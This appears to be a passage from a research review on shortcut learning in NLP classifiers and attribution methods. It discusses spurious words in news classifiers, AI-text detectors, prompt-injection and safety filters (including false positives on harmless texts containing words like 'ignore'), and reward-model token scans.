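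Limiting the rank after training works differently from limiting it during training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into components ordered by size. Keeping only the largest components cut a measure of shortcut reliance on CivilComments to as little as a fifth of its original value and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. LoRA models trained at the same rank did not show the same benefit, so the improvement seems to come from removing particular components that fine-tuning had learned. Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary.

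Planted tokens are extreme cases, but ordinary words that occur mostly with one label in the training data also have unusual influence. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) found that such words contributed significantly more to predictions than randomly chosen words did. Its method of penalising reliance on these words during training improved accuracy on adversarial test data while keeping good accuracy on ordinary data.

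### How fine-tuning moves a word

Before fine-tuning, a language model's representation of "Spielberg" reflects how people use the name in general text. Chew and colleagues found that its nearest neighbours in RoBERTa included "spiegel", "goldberg" and "zimmerman". After fine-tuning on SST-2, where 92% of the training texts that contain the name are positive, its neighbours included "exquisite", "remarkable" and "lasting". The classifier now represented the name much like words of praise, which would explain why attribution methods can give the name and those words similar scores.

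The same happened to words with a planted association. When all training reviews with "book" were positive, the word's neighbours changed from words such as "library" and "cook" to "perfect" and "remarkable". When all comments with "people" in a toxicity dataset were toxic, the neighbours of "people" changed from "women" and "citizens" to insults. In book and movie reviews, the shift was weaker when only 80 or 90% of the labels matched the pattern.

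It is less clear that the movement causes the shortcut. Chew and colleagues gave the model each word as a complete text and compared the outputs of its last layer. Fine-tuning trains that layer to separate the labels, so any word the model classifies as positive will probably end up near other positive words. The word's new neighbours may therefore only be another sign that the classifier relies on it.

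Better evidence comes from classifiers that Chew and colleagues trained while restricting how far the representations could change. The table gives their accuracy on Amazon reviews with the planted pattern for "book" and "movie", and on reviews that contain these words but lack the pattern:

| Training method | With the pattern | Without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
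| Encoder frozen, only the classification layer trained | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then last layer retrained on unbiased reviews | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased reviews only | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The penalty removed most of the damage, which suggests that changes inside the encoder contribute to the shortcut. They don't fully explain it, because the classifier with a frozen encoder still lost 12 points without the pattern, so its classification layer must have learned the association by itself. Retraining only the last layer also recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the fine-tuned encoder had kept much of the information needed to judge these reviews. Chew and colleagues' description of the words as losing their meaning therefore seems too strong.

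### When in training a classifier learns a shortcut

Researchers often report that neural networks learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, summarises evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complex statistics. Language models likewise learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs early in pretraining. An association between one word and a label is among the simplest patterns in text, so a classifier should learn it early. Another possibility the paper mentions is that networks favour frequent patterns, many of which happen to be simple.

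Du and colleagues tried to show that text classifiers learn shortcuts first. They began by ranking words by local mutual information with a label:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × ln[ p(y given w) / p(y) ]

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, so common words rank higher than under pointwise mutual information. The top 5% of words were mostly function words, punctuation, numbers and negations. In 25.3% of the MNLI training pairs, the word with the highest integrated-gradients score came from this top 5%, and in 66.0% at least one of the three highest-scoring words did. Du and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong preference for such words, but function words and punctuation make up a large part of any English text, so randomly chosen words could give similar figures. These figures need a chance baseline like the one Beyer and Frassinelli used.

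Du and colleagues then split the MNLI training pairs into a half with strong shortcuts and a half without, and trained BERT on one half after the other. During the first epoch (the first pass through the training data), the shortcut half quickly raised validation accuracy. The other half lowered it when it came second. They conclude that the classifier also learns the shortcut pairs first in normal training.

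This conclusion is partly built into the method. One of the two criteria for calling a pair a shortcut was that its word scores after the first epoch already resembled the final model's, so some of the pairs in the shortcut half were already known to be learned early. Their standard procedure also kept the encoder frozen during the first epoch, so the early learning happened only in the classification layers.

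Evidence from other tasks points the same way. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) cites reading-comprehension models that learned a shortcut in the first few training steps. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), the language model OLMo2's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in pretraining, then recovered and levelled off. The paper suggests that attention components that favour the non-negated answer may have formed during this drop.

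In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked a planted shortcut during fine-tuning by computing word scores after each of five epochs. In 80% of the training texts, a special token at the start indicated the label. The token's share of total attribution peaked around the third epoch, although accuracy on clean validation texts remained high. That accuracy was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than after training on clean texts, but a developer would notice the difference only by training both versions.

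Dhayalkar also reports that word scores stabilised at the third epoch in every run, but the definition of stability almost guarantees this. Drift is the change in the word ranking from one epoch to the next, and scores count as stable at the first epoch where the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the run's median drift. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If drift falls steadily, their median is the average for epochs 3 and 4, so the result is always the third epoch. The peak in the planted token's share does not depend on this definition. However, the scores came from gradient times input, so the decline after the peak may reflect a change in the gradients as well as a change in what the classifier relied on.

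If classifiers do learn shortcuts early, stopping training early does little to prevent them. It may even be harmful, since the survey cites experiments in which more epochs greatly improved accuracy on data unlike the training data. Stopping early works better against overfitting, which usually grows later as the classifier fits the training texts it still gets wrong. A developer who saves a copy of the classifier after every epoch can therefore check when a word became influential. If that happened only in the last epochs, the influence is more likely to come from chance patterns, though this check doesn't replace a test on new labelled data.

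Word scores in log-odds cannot be compared directly between epochs, because a classifier often becomes more confident as training continues. If all its log-odds double, including those for masked texts, every Shapley value doubles too, although the words' relative importance has not changed. Dividing each word's score by the average absolute score of all words in the same epoch removes this effect.

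### Word scores from an overfitted classifier

Overfitting can also make the attribution methods themselves less reliable. Bartička (2023), in *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, a master's thesis, fine-tuned BERT on SST for between one and five epochs. In the standard runs, which lasted three epochs, the models overfitted. Bartička measured how often the highest-scoring word was also the one that people had rated as most strongly supporting the sentence's sentiment:

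| Method | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 500 subsets | 0.413 | 0.401 | 0.406 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 0.340 | 0.314 | 0.242 |
| Gradient times input | 0.135 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| Random scores | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.057 |

Integrated gradients' agreement with people about which words matter fell by more than a quarter, while KernelSHAP's hardly changed. This difference suggests that the gradient-based scores themselves got worse. An overfitted classifier may really rely on words that people consider unimportant, but that should have lowered KernelSHAP's agreement too, since it explained the same models.

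Bartička's explanation is that an overfitted model behaves sensibly near its training texts but erratically between them. Integrated gradients computes gradients at artificial blends of a baseline and the real text, where they may fluctuate. After five epochs, increasing the number of steps along this path from 20 to 100 raised the agreement only from 0.205 to 0.242, still far below the figure for one epoch.

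Two choices in the thesis may have made the decline worse. Bartička used a baseline of zeros, which Bastings and colleagues found to work badly on BERT. Bartička also took the plain gradients of probabilities instead of logits. If the integrated gradients used probabilities too, growing confidence would have flattened the output along more of the path. Using a [MASK] baseline and logits might therefore reduce the problem.

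KernelSHAP is the safer choice for a classifier that may be overfitted, provided the analyst can run enough subsets. Sentences in SST average only about 24 tokens. On Czech news articles averaging 292 tokens, where the classifiers were not overfitted, KernelSHAP with 500 subsets agreed less well with editors' keywords than integrated gradients did. For one of the models, raising the number of subsets to 2,000 improved KernelSHAP's agreement on the top five words from 0.155 to 0.217, but integrated gradients with only 20 steps averaged 0.286 on models of that type.

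## Irrelevant influential words found in real classifiers

Besides ratings in film reviews, researchers have found suspicious words in news classifiers, detectors of AI-written text, safety filters and reward models. Some of these studies only computed word scores, while others also tested the classifier on texts that should expose the problem.

### News topics

AG News has four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) explained a RoBERTa classifier's predictions on AG News with several methods, including Shapley values estimated from 25 random orders per text. For each topic, they added up every token's scores over the articles the classifier assigned to that topic, giving more weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia. They then looked for tokens that ranked in the top 50 for more than one topic.

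The World and Sports topics shared 20 of their top 50 tokens ranked by Shapley value, including "Tuesday", "Wednesday", "Thursday", "Reuters" and "AP". The three weekdays were also in the top 50 for Business, and "Reuters" was in the top 50 for all four topics. Other shared tokens, such as "ONDON" and "ASHINGTON", are pieces of the capitalised city names that open many agency reports. Integrated gradients and a method that hides three neighbouring tokens at a time gave similar lists.

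Hou and Castanon blame the attribution methods for this. They argue that an important word should point to one topic, and their own method, which computes scores from a middle layer of the network instead of the embeddings, produced very little overlap. But with four topics, a word can be useful without pointing to just one. The weekdays did not appear among the tokens that Sci/Tech shared with Sports or Business, so they were probably not in Sci/Tech's top 50. "Tuesday" may therefore be evidence against Sci/Tech, which would make the other three topics more likely. One published list shows weekdays shared by World and Sci/Tech, but it is probably a mistake, because it repeats the World and Business list word for word and contradicts the others.

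A masking test also supports the Shapley values. Accuracy averaged over all stages of masking was 0.57 when the tokens with the highest Shapley values were masked first, 0.74 with Hou and Castanon's method and 0.84 in random order. However, the test masked whichever tokens ranked highest in each article, so it does not show that weekdays or agency names influence the classifier. The way the lists were compiled may exaggerate the influence of these words. Sums favour common words, and the Wikipedia weighting favours words that are common in news but rare in an encyclopedia, which is probably true of weekdays and agency names. The study did not test single words, although deleting "on Tuesday" from articles would be easy and would usually leave a grammatical sentence on the same topic.

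### News bias

Ghosh used SHAP to compare two transformers that label sentences from news articles as biased or neutral. Both models, bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, are fine-tuned on BABE, a set of sentences labeled by experts. DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT is a RoBERTa model with additional pretraining for this subject. Most of the words with the highest mean absolute scores were loaded words relevant to the task, such as "dubious" and "bloated" for bias-detector and "heartlessness" and "flippantly" for DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT.

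Less relevant words were influential in bias-detector's mistakes. In neutral sentences that it labelled biased, the most influential words included "illegal", which raised the probability of bias by 0.14 on average, and "said", "tuesday" and "could", which lowered it by 0.11 to 0.13. The day of the week has no bearing on whether a sentence is biased. The model may have learned that dates are typical of factual reports, in which case "tuesday" pushed it towards the correct label, neutral, for a poor reason.

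Bias-detector's word scores had a larger mean absolute value in the neutral sentences it wrongly flagged than in the biased sentences it correctly flagged, while the other model showed the opposite pattern. Ghosh concludes that the evidence behind bias-detector's mistakes was stronger than the evidence behind its correct decisions. But the mean absolute value also counts words that oppose the prediction, as "said" and "tuesday" did, so the larger scores may reflect conflicting evidence instead.

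Bias-detector relied mainly on evaluative language, whether its classifications were right or wrong. DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT also relied on such language when it was right, but its mistakes involved more function words and words about time. This comparison covers only 37 mistakes by the first model and 12 by the second.

Ghosh gives false positive rates of 15.6% for bias-detector and 5.7% for DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, but these figures match the shares of false positives among the sentences selected for explanation (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that bias-detector wrongly flagged about 8.4% of all neutral sentences and DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT about 2.7%. DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT also missed 30% of the biased sentences, compared with 20% for bias-detector, so its lower false positive rate may be partly due to flagging fewer sentences overall. The study did not examine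 the missed sentences or test any word by removing or replacing it.

### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text can learn any difference between its human and AI training texts, including differences that have nothing to do with how language models write. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) tested DistilBERT and RoBERTa detectors on short news articles, 1,199 written by people and 3,597 by the language models Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. A RoBERTa detector trained on a narrow set of mostly question-and-answer texts wrongly flagged 520 of the human articles. Another, trained on a more varied collection, wrongly flagged only one but missed 52% of the AI-written articles.

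Morloher and colleagues computed SHAP values for 50 AI-written articles that the second RoBERTa detector had recognised. The words that pushed it most strongly towards "AI" included "If", "interested" and "questions". They trace these words to closing invitations, such as asking interested readers to get in touch, which they consider typical of language models trained to be helpful.

The instructions given to the language models may better explain how often these words appeared. The models were told to write as a local reporter for a neighbourhood app, where such invitations are natural, while the human articles were national news. The scores suggest that the detector responds to "interested", but the word may be much rarer in other AI-written news.

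Specific names seemed to have the opposite effect. In an AI-written report of an invented trial, "Mesa County Courthouse" and "Judge Rosemary Barkett" pushed the detectors towards "human", and both detectors classified the report as human-written with near certainty. Morloher and colleagues call this a specificity bias. However, their evidence comes from a few articles, and not all names had this effect. "Sally" was among the words that marked articles as AI-written, and "John" pushed a human-written Wikipedia article towards "AI". Researchers could test for the bias directly by replacing the names in many articles with vaguer descriptions and measuring how the predictions change.

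The Wikipedia article came from a second test, in which the same RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 339 of 2,000 introductions written by people. Morloher and colleagues suggest that the detector mistakes formal, uniform prose for AI writing, but they did not measure uniformity. In one flagged article, the high-scoring words included "John", "original" and "an", which all scored exactly 0.0149. The identical scores suggest that SHAP left these words in an undivided passage, so none of them necessarily matters by itself.

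Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, studied the same problem without transformers or word scores. They trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and two decision-tree methods (random forest and XGBoost) on 30 measurements of each document, such as its length, readability and share of pronouns.

XGBoost had an F1 score of 96.9 out of 100 on the PAN CLEF dataset, whose human texts come largely from fiction, but 67.2 on COLING, whose human texts come from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. SHAP values showed that the most influential measurements differed markedly between the two datasets. One reason may be that, on average, people used modal verbs such as "might" more often than AI did in PAN CLEF but slightly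 less often in COLING. A detector that learned from PAN CLEF to treat modal verbs as a sign of human writing would make mistakes on COLING.

However, the drop from 96.9 to 67.2 partly reflects the difficulty of COLING. Logistic regression scored 76.5 on COLING when trained on PAN CLEF, slightly more than the 75.5 it scored when trained on COLING itself. Both scores look poor, because labelling every text "AI" would score about 77 if the COLING test set contains the same 62% of AI-written texts as the development set. The effect of changing the training source is clearer for XGBoost, which scored 78.5 on COLING when trained there, 11 points more than when trained on PAN CLEF.

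### Harmless texts that safety filters block

Prompt-safety filters are classifiers that check text before it reaches a language model. Some look for attempts to override the model's instructions. The word "ignore" is common in the malicious texts used to train these filters, but it is also common in ordinary questions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, give the example of a user asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code. The filter ProtectAI v2 labelled the question malicious and gave "ignore" a very high attention weight.

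Attention weights are weak evidence, so the more useful part of the study is NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless texts that contain such trigger words. Li and Liu compared word frequencies in malicious and harmless datasets to find candidates, and three people with security expertise helped to select the final list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 texts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked that all of them were harmless. The table shows what share of these texts each filter wrongly flagged, and what share of harmless texts from two other test sets:

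| Filter | NotInject | Other harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The first three filters flagged most harmless texts, with or without trigger words, so trigger words cannot fully explain their results on NotInject. ProtectAI v2's results are better evidence that trigger words cause false positives, because it classified most other harmless texts correctly but flagged 43.4% of those with trigger words. The NotInject texts may also differ from the others in topic or style, so comparing each text with a version that lacks the trigger word would give stronger evidence.

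Li and Liu also trained their own filter, based on the encoder DeBERTa, and tried to remove its reliance on single words. They gave the filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labelled malicious. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless texts containing random combinations of these tokens, and Li and Liu added 1,000 of them to the training data. Retraining the filter from scratch raised its accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%. Continuing to fine-tune the existing filter raised it only to 68.1%, so the first round of training seems to have been hard to undo. Retraining did not make the filter worse at recognising malicious texts.

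The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the new training texts in much the same way as the test texts, with one to three suspicious words in each. Accuracy on the other harmless texts rose less, from 81.4% to 85.7%.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight filters on NotInject, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the number of harmless texts that each filter wrongly flagged, out of 113 in each column:

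| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.8%) | 6 (5.3%) | 12 (10.6%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite Guardian's rise from 2 to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). The counts for the other filters are too small to show a trend.

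These rates are far lower than most of the 2024 rates, but they are not good evidence that filters have improved. Llama Guard 3 flagged one of the 339 texts in each study. Most of the filters in the second table screen mainly for harmful content, and the word "ignore" is not an obvious sign of it.

Such filters have their own trigger words. Lek and colleagues also tested them on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72% of these prompts, the larger one 27%, WildGuard 23% and LLaDA-Guard 12%.

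Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and compares how well it can restore them when it assumes the text is safe and when it assumes the text is unsafe. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the decision depend on the whole text instead of a few striking words. The NotInject results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because ShieldGemma also made no mistakes there and it predicts the label directly. A more informative comparison used LLaDA-Guard's own weights for both methods. Restoring the text gave better classification than predicting the label directly on all five test sets, but these did not include NotInject.

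### Scoring every token with a reward model

Reward models score a response with a single number. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete answer, which came to about 128,000 answers for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma 2.

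The scan scores single tokens, unlike attribution within a text, so it does not have to divide an output among words and has no sampling error. It also covers rare words that may not occur in any test set. But it does not measure interactions between words in an answer, and a word that scores badly alone may do little harm in a longer answer. The scan resembles scoring each word with the other words removed, except that the question is always present.

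The models' scores differed considerably. One model scored words such as "love" and "wonder" highest, while another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring tokens included insults, words for violence and fragments of computer code, but also neutral names for groups of people. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a website where users rank things, people and concepts in pairs. Among about 7,500 items, "Black people" came roughly 203rd in the users' ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'.

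Christian and colleagues suspect that names of groups often appear in rejected responses in the training data, as identity words do in toxic comments. They could not confirm this because the training data are poorly documented. The website's users are also not a representative sample, and the name of any group is an odd answer to the question. Comparing the scores of different groups' names would distinguish a bias against particular groups from a tendency to give any group's name a low score.

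In one reward model, a search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" in answers to questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever. Only the result for the greatest thing is suspicious, since a reward model should give a low score to an answer that calls a group of people the worst thing ever.

Common words also tended to score higher in the scan, although how common a word is should have little bearing on whether it is a good answer. Positive words are more common, but after adjustment for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models for the question about the greatest thing and in eight for the question about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from pretraining, when the underlying language models learn which words are likely. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from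 Pretraining* (2026) examines this idea by combining the token scan with controlled training experiments.

### Findings that rest on scores alone

Attribution scores are the only evidence that the models rely on the weekdays and agency names in AG News, the words in the news-bias models and the names in the AI-text detectors. The bias models and the detectors do make errors, but no one has shown that these words cause them. Pudasaini and colleagues' classifiers scored lower on a new source, but the lower scores do not show which measurements were responsible. The NotInject results come from the filters' decisions on whole texts, but without matching texts that lack the trigger words. The reward-model scan also measures outputs directly, but mostly for one-word answers, so the effect of the same words in ordinary responses is still untested.
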